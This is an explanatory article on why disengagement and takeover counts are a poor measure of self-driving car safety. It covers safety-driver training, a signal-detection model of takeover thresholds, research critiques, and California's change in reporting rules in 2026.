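# What disengagement counts say about the safety of self-driving cars

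## What a disengagement is and what safety drivers are trained to do

Companies that develop self-driving cars test them on public roads with a trained employee, called a safety driver, in the driver's seat. The safety driver watches the car drive itself and can take control immediately. A disengagement happens whenever automated driving ends during a trip, whether the car or the safety driver ends it. Companies, regulators and journalists have used disengagement counts to judge how close a car is to driving safely on its own.

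*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical disengagement in the testing program of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. The speeds and timings here are added for illustration. A test car is traveling at 25 miles per hour with another car behind it, and a pedestrian is standing on the sidewalk near a crosswalk. In the first second, the test car detects the pedestrian and starts to brake, although the pedestrian has not moved toward the road. A second later, the safety driver feels the car slowing, looks at the pedestrian and judges that they don't intend to cross. By the third second, automated driving is off and the safety driver is steering and pressing the accelerator. The car passes the crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The company logs one disengagement, although the pedestrian has not moved and the car behind did not have to brake.

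That log entry records when and where the safety driver took over, but it doesn't show whether the car would have coped on its own. The car might have slowed, waited a moment and driven on, or it might have braked so hard that the car behind ran into it. To find out, engineers need to do further work, such as running a counterfactual simulation, a computer replay that estimates what would have happened if the system had stayed in control.

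### How automated driving ends

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, within set conditions, while it is switched on. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, the driving task includes steering, braking, watching the road and responding to whatever appears on it. The task excludes only strategic choices, such as the destination. Features that keep an ordinary car in its lane or at a distance from the car ahead, while the owner remains the driver, do not qualify as automated driving systems.

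A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive, defined by roads, speeds, weather and hours. For the Waymo cars that Schwall and colleagues studied, the domain was part of the Phoenix area, on roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, day and night, but not in heavy rain or dust storms.

Some disengagements start with the system. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, explains that the software constantly runs diagnostic checks on itself. When a check fails, other code can usually deal with the problem, but during testing the developers prefer to have the system give up control and to look for the cause afterwards. Templeton says many of these events involve no danger.

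A car with nobody at the wheel cannot hand control to a safety driver. According to Waymo's safety report (2020), its cars must instead detect the fault and bring themselves to a safe stop, pulling over where the road and the fault allow it. The same failed check can therefore cause a disengagement in a test car and a roadside stop in a driverless one. A count of system-started disengagements does not directly measure how well the car would have managed that stop.

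A takeover is a disengagement started by the safety driver, and danger is only one reason for it. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* covers an account by Kyle Vogt, co-founder and at the time chief technology officer of Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. Vogt said Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users and sometimes out of caution. GM Authority (2020) also quotes him as saying that in complex enough city traffic, it is "nearly impossible" for even a well-trained and attentive person to avoid touching the wheel. Vogt had an interest in this argument, since Cruise tested in such traffic and looked worse in the published counts as a result. The point still holds for any company that moves from quiet streets to crowded ones.

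People also use the word "disengagement" when automated driving ends for reasons unrelated to any doubt about the car, such as the end of a planned test or a driver's rest break. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, therefore avoided the word in its *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019). Schwall and colleagues kept the broad sense and noted that only a "tiny fraction" of disengagements happen for reasons related to safety. California's former reporting rule used a narrower definition, so counts from different sources may not cover the same events.

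### Testing with a driver and driverless service

In driverless service the automated driving system controls the car for the whole trip, and nobody on board is available to take over. Companies usually introduce it in stages. Early in 2020 Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, and 5% to 10% of them had no one behind the wheel. Schwall and colleagues report 6.1 million miles with a safety driver in 2019, but only 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 through September 2020. Driverless service has since grown to more than 200 million miles, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

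Regulators and companies treat removing the driver as a separate decision. California issues one permit for testing with a person in the driver's seat and another for testing without one, and a company must hold the first to keep the second. Developers of self-driving trucks, which the state allowed on its roads in 2026, must also begin with a safety driver, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company's staff assess each configuration of the system for a specific deployment, considering the risks of that way of operating.

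Driverless cars can still get help from people. Under California's rules, a remote assistant may give information and advice to a car in a situation it cannot handle, but does not steer or brake it. An investigation by US Senator Markey's office found that every company it questioned refused to disclose how often its cars need this help. In an emergency, a remote assistant is a poor substitute for a safety driver, who can brake at once.

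### What safety drivers learn

According to Waymo's 2020 safety report, the company's drivers take classes on the system and how to monitor it, practice on a closed course and complete a defensive driving course. Waymo also runs a program to manage their fatigue.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guidance is much more detailed. It is voluntary but has some influence in the industry. SAE International's *J3018* (2020), a recommended practice for testing on public roads, incorporates its content. The consortium recommends that companies choose people with at least three years of driving experience and no serious traffic violation in the past three years. It wants candidates to be interested in new technology without being naively confident in it, and to "expect and anticipate failure" even after long stretches in which the car has made no mistake.

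Training then proceeds in steps:

- Recruits first improve their ordinary driving, including evasive maneuvers, and must pass a written exam and a driving test.
- They learn how the sensors and software work, where their limits lie and how to tell whether the system is on or off.
- On a closed course, instructors deliberately cause faults or set up situations that the system cannot handle, so that the recruit has to step in. The consortium rules out this exercise on public roads.
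- Finally, recruits work in traffic under the eye of experienced staff, often starting as the second person in the car.

The consortium suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving and bans personal phones on the road. For early testing, it recommends a crew of two, so that one person can concentrate on safety while the other takes notes and watches the system. It also recommends that companies monitor drivers with equipment that tracks alertness, eye direction, head position and whether the hands are on or near the wheel. The equipment either sounds a warning immediately or stores data for periodic review. Such equipment can show that a driver was looking at the road, but not whether a particular takeover was necessary.

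The consortium acknowledges that the driver's job gets harder as the system improves, because failures become rarer and the driver has to stay alert for longer with less to do. Monitoring therefore becomes more important.

California now sets minimum legal requirements for test drivers and their training. A test driver must have held a license for three years and must not have been at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone. The company's training program must cover the capabilities and limits of its system and include practice in recovering from hazardous situations. It must also match the driver's experience to the maturity of the technology.

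### When to take over

None of this guidance sets a distance, speed or number of seconds at which the safety driver must act. California DMV requires a person who can take over immediately, but lets the driver and the company decide when to do so. The consortium comes closest to an instruction. It recommends training that enables drivers to recognize the system's limits and take control "prior to a potentially unsafe condition", which means acting before there is any danger to record.

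Describing its 2021 testing in San Francisco, Waymo wrote that its specialists could take over "when they felt appropriate". Templeton writes more explicitly that safety drivers learn to disengage if they feel at all uncomfortable, and so will often do it when there is no need. In an earlier article for Robohub (2017), he wrote of his own training that "we are told to intervene at any sign of a problem". His account is one person's testimony, and companies rarely publish the wording of their instructions, but it agrees with the consortium's advice and with what Waymo has published.

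Dmitri Dolgov, one of Waymo's senior engineers, gave a second motive for a low disengagement threshold in *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017). He explained that Waymo used every disengagement to teach and refine the car, and that "that's why we set our thresholds for disengages conservatively". A low threshold gave Waymo's engineers more events to work with, and from each one they could build hundreds of related scenarios in simulation, sometimes thousands, by varying the position and speed of the other road users.

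The same post announced that Waymo's rate of safety-related disengagements in California had fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles in a year, and presented the fall as evidence of better technology. Better technology may well explain the fall, but if a company chooses its threshold, readers can't credit the whole improvement to the car without knowing that the threshold stayed the same, which the post does not address.

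### Why caution is the right policy

A car approaching the pedestrian at the crosswalk at 25 miles per hour covers about 37 feet every second. A safety driver who waits one more second to see what the system will do loses that much room for braking. Even if the driver thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the car will hit someone, taking over is clearly right, because an unnecessary takeover does almost no harm and a collision could kill. If that estimate is accurate, 999 of every 1,000 such takeovers will be precautionary, meaning that there would have been no collision even if the driver had done nothing.

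Pedestrians and other motorists have not agreed to take part in a test, which strengthens the case for taking over early. A company could learn more about its system by telling safety drivers to wait until a collision was nearly certain, but that would put other people at risk.

When safety drivers take over as a precaution, testing becomes a poorer measure of how safe the car is on its own. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that because takeovers reduce risk during testing, an event with a safety driver on board may end differently than it would have if the same car had been driving alone. California's regulators came to a similar view of disengagement counts. They explain in the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* that the state's old disengagement reports included precautionary interventions, and that they now want data on actual failures.

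### Three quantities

Discussions of test results often confuse three quantities: all takeovers, takeovers that prevented a collision, and missed takeovers, which are dangerous situations where the driver acted too late. In an invented example, a company's cars drive one million miles with safety drivers, who take over 400 times. Four of those takeovers prevent a collision, and in the other 396 cases nothing would have happened anyway. There is also one missed takeover, which ends in a collision.

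| Quantity | Definition | Value per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover rate | Takeovers per mile | 400 |
| Supervised collision rate | Collisions per mile with a safety driver on board | 1 |
| Unsupervised risk | Collisions per mile that the same system would have with no safety driver | 5 |

Before the driver leaves the car, the public, regulators and the company want to know the unsupervised risk. Where the sources allow it, analysts also weight this risk by severity, since a scraped bumper should not count as much as a dead pedestrian. Neither the takeover rate nor the supervised collision rate measures unsupervised risk. The takeover rate depends on the driver's caution as well as the car's mistakes, and the supervised collision rate reflects the combined performance of the system and the driver.

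As long as no takeover itself causes a collision, the quantities are related in a simple way:

unsupervised risk = supervised collision rate + rate of takeovers that prevented a collision

The company in the example knows it had one collision and 400 takeovers, but it can't tell which four takeovers prevented a collision, because once the driver takes over, no one can see what the car would have done. Based on those two counts alone, the collision rate without a safety driver could be as low as 1 per million miles, if every takeover was precautionary, or as high as 401, if every takeover prevented a collision.

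Driverless miles measure risk directly, and Waymo now has a great many of them. A company about to remove its safety drivers for the first time has none, so it has to estimate the risk from what happened while the drivers were still in the car.

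## How a driver's readiness to take over changes the count

In the example with 400 takeovers and one collision, the counts alone were consistent with an unsupervised risk of anywhere from 1 to 401 collisions per million miles. Drivers who step in more readily make more precautionary takeovers, so two companies could test identical software on identical roads and report very different counts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, gives a simple way to calculate how much the counts would differ.

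### The safety driver as a detector

In *Beyond detection rate*, a paper about why people get worse at watching for rare events, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain the theory. An observer has to decide repeatedly whether a signal is present. The evidence is stronger on average when there is a signal, but it varies, so it is sometimes strong when there is no signal and weak when there is one. The observer therefore needs a threshold, and answers "present" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

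For a safety driver, the signal is a situation that would end in a collision if the system stayed in control. The evidence is anything that makes the driver uneasy, such as braking that starts late or a cyclist the car doesn't seem to have noticed. When the unease passes the driver's threshold, the driver takes over. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Driver takes over | Driver leaves the system in control |
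|---|---|---|
| Situation would end in a collision | Hit: the takeover prevents a collision | Miss: a missed takeover |
| Situation would end harmlessly | False alarm: a precautionary takeover | Correct rejection: the car drives on |

The takeover count is the sum of hits and false alarms.

A driver who wants fewer misses can lower the threshold and act on weaker signs of trouble. But some harmless situations look as bad as some dangerous ones, so the driver will also take over in more of the harmless ones. Hits and false alarms therefore rise and fall together as the threshold changes. To get more hits and fewer false alarms, the driver has to become better at telling dangerous situations from harmless ones, for example by learning that the car always brakes late behind parked vans but does stop. Skinner and Giesbrecht call this ability sensitivity, and define it as the distance between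 the average strength of the evidence with a signal and without one.

### One car, two crews

Suppose that in a million miles, a company's self-driving cars encounter 100 situations that would end in a collision if the driver didn't take over, and 20,000 that look risky but would end harmlessly. Cautious drivers take over in 99 of the dangerous situations and 30% of the harmless ones. Reluctant drivers take over in 80 of the dangerous situations and 1% of the harmless ones. These hypothetical figures assume that a takeover in a dangerous situation always prevents the collision and that no takeover causes one. The last column shows cautious drivers with software that leads to only 10 dangerous situations.

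| Per million miles | Cautious drivers | Reluctant drivers | Cautious drivers, safer software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Hits | 99 | 80 | 9.9 |
| False alarms | 6,000 | 200 | 6,000 |
| All takeovers | 6,099 | 280 | about 6,010 |
| Collisions with a safety driver on board | 1 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Unsupervised risk | 100 | 100 | 10 |

The software is the same in the first two columns, and without a driver it would have 100 collisions. But the cautious drivers' car would look about 22 times worse if we compared the columns by takeovers, and 20 times better if we compared them by collisions.

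The two crews are also about equally good at recognizing danger. If the driver's unease follows a normal distribution in both kinds of situation, with the same spread, then

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For the cautious drivers this gives 2.33 − (−0.52), or 2.85, and for the reluctant drivers 0.84 − (−2.33), or 3.17. The reluctant drivers are slightly better at telling danger from harmless oddity, yet they have 20 times as many collisions, because they wait for stronger evidence. Their threshold lies 2.3 standard deviations above the average harmless situation, while the cautious drivers' threshold lies only 0.5 above it.

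Fatigue can lead to the same number of collisions as reluctance but a very different number of takeovers. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that a higher threshold lowers both hits and false alarms, whereas a loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms. A tired crew might catch 80 of the 100 dangerous situations and take over in 35% of the harmless ones. It would have 20 collisions, like the reluctant crew, but 7,080 takeovers instead of 280. Skinner and Giesbrecht complain that researchers in their field often record only the share of signals that people catch, which isn't enough to tell the two causes apart. Anyone who judges a self-driving car by its takeovers has even less information, because they don't know how many dangerous situations there were.

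### Too high and too low

Public takeover numbers overstate the risk of the car driving unsupervised, by a factor of 61 with the cautious drivers and 2.8 with the reluctant ones. Public collision numbers from supervised testing understate that risk, by a factor of 100 with the cautious drivers and 5 with the reluctant ones. Both errors are larger with cautious drivers, so the company that tests most responsibly publishes the numbers that are furthest from its car's unsupervised risk.

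Correcting for this by dividing takeovers by some standard number would be hard, for reasons RAND, a US research organization, gives in *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018). RAND classes disengagements as a leading measure, meaning an event that comes before harm and happens often enough to be counted long before collisions can be. To stand in for collisions, such a measure should have a link to them that does not depend on the circumstances. In the example, the cautious drivers take over about 62 times for each collision they prevent and the reluctant drivers 3.5 times, so the link depends heavily on who is driving. RAND notes that disengagements are sensitive to the driver's tolerance for risk and to training, which may reflect how much risk the company is willing to take.

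Real crews are probably closer to the cautious one. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) found that drivers started about 89% of the disengagements that companies reported to California for 2022, and 84% for 2023. In many of these cases, drivers acted out of "an abundance of caution" because they had instructions to disengage if they had any doubts. Khan and colleagues don't give a figure for these cautious disengagements, and the share that drivers started doesn't provide one, since a driver can also have a very good reason to disengage. Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo estimates the split between cautious and necessary takeovers for its own cars by simulating what would have happened without each takeover.

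### Safer software, nearly the same count

In the last column of the table, the software is ten times safer, but the number of takeovers has fallen by only 89, or 1.5%. Even if nothing had changed, a count of about 6,000 independent events would typically vary by nearly 80 from one million miles to the next. The company could therefore make its car ten times safer and not be able to detect the improvement in the takeover count. The supervised collision rate would fall from one per million miles to one per ten million, but confirming that would take tens of millions of miles.

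The count can also fall while the unsupervised risk stays the same. Suppose the engineers make the car smoother, so that it stops doing many of the harmless things that worry people. The 20,000 doubtful situations fall to 10,000, and the 100 dangerous ones remain. The cautious drivers now take over 3,099 times, about half as often as before, but the unsupervised risk is still 100. Passengers would have good reason to like this update, but the halved count is not evidence that the car could do without its driver.

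### When a falling count carries information

If the drivers, their instructions and the roads all stay the same, the drivers should take over in roughly constant shares of the dangerous and harmless situations. A falling takeover rate then means that the car's software is creating fewer situations that alarm them, but not necessarily fewer dangerous ones. In the example, removing every dangerous situation would lower the cautious drivers' count by at most 99 takeovers, so any drop beyond 99 has to come from harmless situations.

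The reluctant drivers' count is more informative, because it would fall by 26% with the safer software, from 280 to 208. But in a million miles of testing with the original software, the reluctant drivers would have 20 collisions, compared with one for the cautious drivers. No company should accept that many more collisions to get better data.

Engineers inside a company can hold conditions steady much more easily than outsiders can. In HackerNoon's *Why miles per disengagement misses the point*, the self-driving truck company Starsky Robotics describes how the same truck could have several disengagements one week on a difficult highway with construction and heavy traffic, and none the next week on an easy route. Starsky thought the metric might be useful for comparing versions of its software on similar runs, but it preferred more direct measures, such as how well the truck kept to the center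 of its lane.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether conditions were similar. In a report on safety arguments for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list what California's data left out. The data didn't include road types, although a car on a controlled-access highway probably needs fewer takeovers than one on crowded city streets. The technology could change within a year, and a company could change when the system itself gives up control. Some drivers are also readier than others to take over, and a driver who comes to trust the car may take over less often even if the software hasn't changed. Bloomfield and colleagues think a company with full access to its own test records could deal with several of these problems if it assesses how its drivers' experience affects their takeovers.

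Sorting takeovers by what would have happened without them would also help. In *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, Brad Templeton suggested categories for dangerous acts that lead to contact, dangerous acts that only break the rules of the road, excessive caution by the car, and driver concerns that simulation shows to be misplaced. He did not want to penalize companies for having cautious drivers, so a precautionary takeover would still appear in the record but would not count against the car. He thought the categories would be hard to enforce without audits.

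### When the count is too low

Takeover counts can also understate risk. The count is lower than the number of collisions the car would have alone whenever missed dangers outnumber unnecessary takeovers. For example, an inattentive crew might catch 40 of 100 dangerous situations and take over in only 20 of 20,000 harmless ones. It would record 60 takeovers, although the car would have had 100 collisions alone.

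That crew would also have 60 collisions, so its car would not look safe. In real traffic, the collision count is a weaker warning, because dangerous situations often end well by luck, as when a pedestrian steps back or another driver brakes. If only one in ten of the situations that the crew missed ended in contact, there would be six collisions, and the other 54 misses would appear in neither the takeover count nor the collision record. Bloomfield and colleagues make a similar point about components. They argue that disengagement data probably underrepresent sensor failures, because a company may not report a failure that another part of the system made up for, or one that nobody detected and that caused no crash.

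A low takeover count can come from good software or from drivers who have stopped noticing problems. The count also doesn't show how often attentive people miss a failure, which has to be measured in experiments.

### The case against reading safety from the trend

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that nobody should judge the safety of a self-driving car from its disengagement trend, because an accurate forecast of disengagements is not a forecast of accidents. In earlier work, they had fitted software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's published disengagements. Engineers use these models to forecast how often a program will fail as its developers improve it. The models were useful for forecasting the disengagement rate, and Zhao and colleagues still recommend them for planning road tests.

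Zhao and colleagues first describe errors that can make disengagement counts too high or too low. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily because they doubt that the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern, or because the ride is uncomfortable. Drivers and systems also both fail to recognize some dangerous situations, which then pass without consequence. Zhao and colleagues argue that these errors do not stay constant, because the driver changes along with the software, so an analyst would not be able to estimate them once and subtract them.

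A driver who has watched the car handle a thousand junctions has less reason to expect trouble at the next one. According to Zhao and colleagues, better software most likely makes drivers less aware of their surroundings and slower to believe that the car needs help. In the threshold model, their threshold rises and their sensitivity falls. The higher threshold reduces takeovers just when the company expects better software to reduce them, so the published trend overstates the software's improvement. RAND adds that drivers who rarely need to act may lose skill.

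Zhao and colleagues also point out that the kinds of failure can change. Developers tend to fix the problems they know about, and a driver who was good at catching the old failures may be worse at catching the new ones. For example, an early version of the software might often drift slowly out of its lane, which gives the driver plenty of warning, while a later version might almost never drift but occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian. An equally attentive driver could have a lower hit rate with the later version.

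They base this part of their case mainly on reasoning about how people supervise machines, and they offer no measurements of safety drivers' trust. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) summarizes some related findings. Researchers who studied California's reports from 2015 to 2017 estimated that drivers took 0.83 to 0.87 seconds on average to react to a disengagement, and expected that time to lengthen as drivers became more comfortable with the car. Researchers in another analysis found that months with many system-started disengagements also had many takeovers, and interpreted this as a sign of how much drivers trusted the car. That is weak evidence, because both numbers also rise in months when the cars drive more miles.

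Zhao and colleagues' argument about updates does not depend on psychology. An update can make a car worse, so a downward trend over many versions of the software does not mean that each version was better than the one before. Zhao and colleagues consider this a particular concern for systems that rely heavily on machine learning. A decision about removing the driver concerns the latest version, and the trend contains the least information about that version. A model that extrapolates from past versions will keep predicting improvement until failures start to occur sooner than expected.

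The cautious drivers from the example show how long that could take. Suppose good updates have reduced the software's rate to 10 dangerous situations per million miles, and the next update raises it to 200. Over the first 100,000 miles, the drivers would take over about 620 times instead of 601, a difference well within the ordinary variation of about 25. There would be only about a one in five chance that they missed any of the dangerous situations. Anyone looking at the takeovers and collisions would therefore be unlikely to notice that the car had become twenty times more dangerous. With no one at the wheel, the car would have about 20 collisions over the same distance.

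### What happens when the number matters

Zhao and colleagues also object that publishing the rate gives companies a reason to improve the rate instead of safety. The quickest way to improve the rate is to raise drivers' threshold for taking over, which requires no change to the software. RAND also warned in 2018 that a safety driver might try to disengage as rarely as possible.

Early in its development, Starsky Robotics displayed miles per disengagement prominently on a status board, and management made clear that investors cared about it. The number improved for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer went out with the truck and found that it still had problems. The safety driver had been letting the truck keep driving through them as long as it didn't threaten other traffic, believing that this helped the company. HackerNoon reports that Starsky then rethought its approach to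 metrics and how it explained them to investors. Nobody had ordered the driver to be less careful, which suggests that strict written instructions alone can't rule out the problem. The account covers one company and gives no figures, but Starsky had little to gain from telling it.

Drivers can also have an incentive to take over too readily. RAND suggests that if a takeover counts only when a simulation shows it was necessary, drivers may become "overly liberal in disengaging", since an unneeded takeover would not count against the company. This is much safer for the public than an incentive to hold back, but the raw count would rise after such a rule came in, even if the car stayed the same. The raw count would also rise if a company retrained its drivers to act earlier, and a reader of the published figures could easily mistake the safer practice for a worse car.

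### What would make the data usable

Zhao and colleagues accept that many disengagements are near misses, and that studying near misses is a powerful way to learn about a system. Engineers can use near misses to judge how far a car that has not yet had an accident is from its safety target, and to correct faults before anyone gets hurt. An engineer who examines a single takeover in which the car failed to yield learns about a fault that needs fixing, whatever the driver's threshold for taking over. Their criticism of the rate applies when someone adds up thousands of takeovers and treats the total as a level of risk.

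Before using the data in a safety argument, Zhao and colleagues would have analysts remove the unnecessary takeovers from the logs and add the dangerous situations that neither the driver nor the system noticed. This would leave a record of hazardous situations that the car's behavior caused. Removing unnecessary takeovers is easier, because each one is already in the log. To find the unnoticed situations, analysts would have to search long stretches of driving in which apparently nothing happened. Zhao and colleagues think better monitoring and log analysis might overcome this difficulty.

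They would also model the driver and the software together, tracking how the machine-learning software changes, how drivers' ability to supervise it changes in response, and how both interact with any separate safety system, such as one that can stop the car. A company would therefore need to estimate its drivers' hit and false alarm rates for each version of the software. Using last year's estimates for this year's car would ignore the change in drivers' ability that worries Zhao and colleagues.

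Even with clean data, a company could not justify extrapolating the trend to a new version without good evidence that every update makes hazardous failures rarer. Zhao and colleagues describe an argument that shows this as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible". They suggest that simulator tests before each release, and libraries of tests for the return of old faults, might help to support one. They consider it quite appropriate, however, to use a forecast from cleaned data as the starting belief in a statistical assessment, and then to confirm or correct that belief with miles driven by the new version. The forecasting model would first have to prove reliable. When it gives 99% confidence, it should turn out to be right, or too pessimistic, about 99% of the time. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested these models at such high confidence levels.

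## What California's disengagement reports recorded, and why the state dropped them

From 2014 to 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. The state published the reports company by company, so anyone could divide a company's disengagements by its miles and compare the result with its competitors'. The last annual set covers December 1, 2024 to November 30, 2025. In a February press release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the California DMV announced that companies had driven more than 9 million test miles in that period. It added that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", although many readers had used them that way. About two months later, the state adopted new rules that abolished the reports.

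### What companies had to report

California's old rule required companies to report disengagements that followed a detected failure of the technology, or that occurred because "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the safety driver to take control immediately. *Express Terms*, a draft that the California DMV released for comment in January 2026, shows the old rule's wording mixed with its proposed replacements.

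Whether a company had to report a disengagement depended largely on how it read the word "required". In the crosswalk example, nothing had failed and nobody was in danger, so on a strict reading the company had nothing to report.

Each entry gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and who or what had ended automated driving. Companies also reported how many miles each car had driven itself each month, but they didn't have to break those miles down by type of road. If 40 of a company's 50 disengagements happened on city streets, a reader couldn't tell whether its cars had more disengagements per mile there or did most of their driving there.

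The reports also left out a lot of driving. According to the California DMV, companies did not have to include tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation. The reports therefore omit Waymo's testing around Phoenix, where the company was introducing driverless rides. Reporting also stopped when a company began to operate under a deployment permit, which it needs for commercial service.

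The rule applied only to systems at Level 3 or above on SAE International's scale of automation. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, the car needs no standby driver in the conditions it was designed for. SAE bases the level on what the manufacturer intends the system to do, so a company that described its system as driver assistance did not have to report disengagements. Under the new rules, the California DMV can consider other evidence, including media reports, when it decides whether a car counts as autonomous. Tesla objected, but the DMV kept the provision.

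### The published rates

Waymo reported 0.80 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2015, when it was still Google's self-driving project, and 0.20 in 2016. By 2019 its rate was 0.076, or about one every 13,000 miles, a drop of about 90% in four years. Cruise reported 0.082 for 2019, or about one every 12,000 miles.

The gap between Waymo's and Cruise's disengagement rates in 2019 is too small to mean anything. If each had driven a million miles at its reported rate, Waymo would have had 76 disengagements and Cruise 82. Counts of that size typically vary by about nine through chance alone. Cruise also tested in heavier traffic, which makes the rates harder to compare.

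The rates also counted only some takeovers. Waymo says very few disengagements are related to safety, so each company had to decide which ones the state's rule covered. A company with 5,000 takeovers in a million miles would report 75 if its staff judged 1.5% of them necessary, and 150 if they judged 3% necessary. The published rate would double without any change in the car or its drivers.

Waymo and Cruise both objected to the measure, although their rates were among the best. Kyle Vogt of Cruise complained that it penalized companies for courtesy, caution and testing on difficult streets. Waymo still objected in 2025, when it proposed in comments to the California DMV that experienced companies report how their collision rates compared with those of human drivers, instead of reporting disengagements. The comparison would cover collisions that caused an injury, set off an airbag or led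 to a police report.

This objection is more credible because it came from companies that ranked well. But Waymo had other reasons to prefer its own proposal. Reporting costs money, and a company with a very large fleet can produce a statistically reliable collision record when a newcomer can't. The department rejected the proposal partly because it would favor large fleets, and partly because it wanted to learn about problems sooner than comparisons of collision records would allow.

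### What researchers could learn from the reports

Khan and colleagues found that safety drivers started most of the disengagements in the reports, often because they had instructions to act on any doubt. But the rule covered only failures and takeovers that safe operation required, so at least some companies seem to have reported precautionary takeovers that fell outside its strict wording. A company that reported only the takeovers it considered necessary would have looked safer than these companies, even with an identical car.

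The reports are also a poor basis for linking disengagements to collisions. A company that drives more will usually have more of both. Dividing by miles removes that effect, but not the effect of how readily drivers take over. In the earlier example, the cautious crew would have more takeovers and fewer collisions than the reluctant crew, even though both supervised the same software.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat California's reports as an example of a more general mistake. Regulators collect data to monitor companies, and other people then use the data as if someone had designed it to compare them. The paper is conceptual and contains no new measurements, but it separates four problems that are easy to run together:

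- The count may not measure the ability that people care about. Takeovers partly measure the driver's caution.
- The count may lack a good measure of exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for the event to happen. A mile on an empty road offers fewer opportunities than a mile downtown.
- The systems may have operated in different conditions. Companies chose their own routes and cars.
- The organization that supplies the data decides what to record, and may have an interest in the result.

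Lin and colleagues accept that company data can be useful, since often only the company has the mileage and sensor records that a proper analysis needs. They recommend that anyone comparing systems first set out an "evaluation contract" that specifies the ability being compared, the outcome, the exposure, the conditions and the standard of comparison. For California, this would have required at least mileage for each type of road and a common rule about which takeovers count.

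They also warn that comparisons over time have to allow for changes in what companies report. The change in 2026 is too large to continue the old series with the new data.

### Why the state dropped the reports

The California DMV first tried to expand the reports. Its April 2025 draft, parts of which remain in its later text, would have made them monthly. Companies would have had to report every disengagement that the safety driver considered appropriate, even if a simulation predicted no crash. The only exceptions were expected disengagements, such as those in a planned test.

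For each disengagement, the company would also have reported the software version and chosen a main cause from a fixed list. The list distinguished between errors in perceiving the surroundings, predicting what other road users would do, and planning the car's own path.

The total from these reports would have been an even worse measure of risk than the old one, because it would have included more precautionary takeovers. But the details would have been much more useful. An analyst could have separated cases where a car detected a cyclist late from cases where its computer failed, and could have compared one software version with the next. Zhao and colleagues had criticized disengagement trends for combining many versions.

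Companies opposed the expansion, arguing in comments to the California DMV that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons and that other measures are more closely connected to safety. Volkswagen suggested hard braking, system failures and traffic violations instead. Waymo estimated that the proposed rules as a whole would cost it tens of millions of dollars over two years, partly because of the monthly disengagement reports. But Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance urged the DMV to keep strong reporting on disengagements. He said he had seen Waymo's cars become less cautious, making illegal turns and failing to yield.

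The department accepted the companies' argument and removed the requirement, explaining that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The companies had an interest in reporting less, but RAND and Zhao and colleagues had made similar criticisms of the count without that interest. Those criticisms are a good reason to stop treating the total as a measure of safety, but a weaker reason to stop collecting reports of individual events, which Zhao and colleagues considered valuable for finding faults.

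### A disagreement about the old rule

In its final statement, the California DMV wrote that the old rule had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary deactivations. The rule's wording was narrower, and Schwall and colleagues at Waymo also read it narrowly in 2020.

The department's description fits its abandoned 2025 draft much better than the rule that was in force, so its staff may have confused the two. The final statement contains at least one other leftover of this kind, in a reply to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority that still lists disengagements among the events companies must report. Staff may instead have been describing what companies did in practice, since the reports contained many precautionary takeovers.

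The published disengagement rates in the old data fall somewhere between the rate of all takeovers and the rate of necessary ones, and where they fall probably differs from company to company.

### What companies report now

The state adopted the new rules on April 28, 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some provisions applied immediately and others would follow over several months.

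A company that tests with safety drivers must now report each takeover that responds to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV defines this as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving task (the "dynamic driving task" in the rules) on a sustained basis. The definition includes cases where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited".

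Each entry in the monthly reports gives the time, the coordinates and a plain-language description of the cause, under headings such as software, hardware, weather or the actions of other road users. The reports no longer use a fixed list that separates perception from prediction and planning, but companies must still state the type of software issue.

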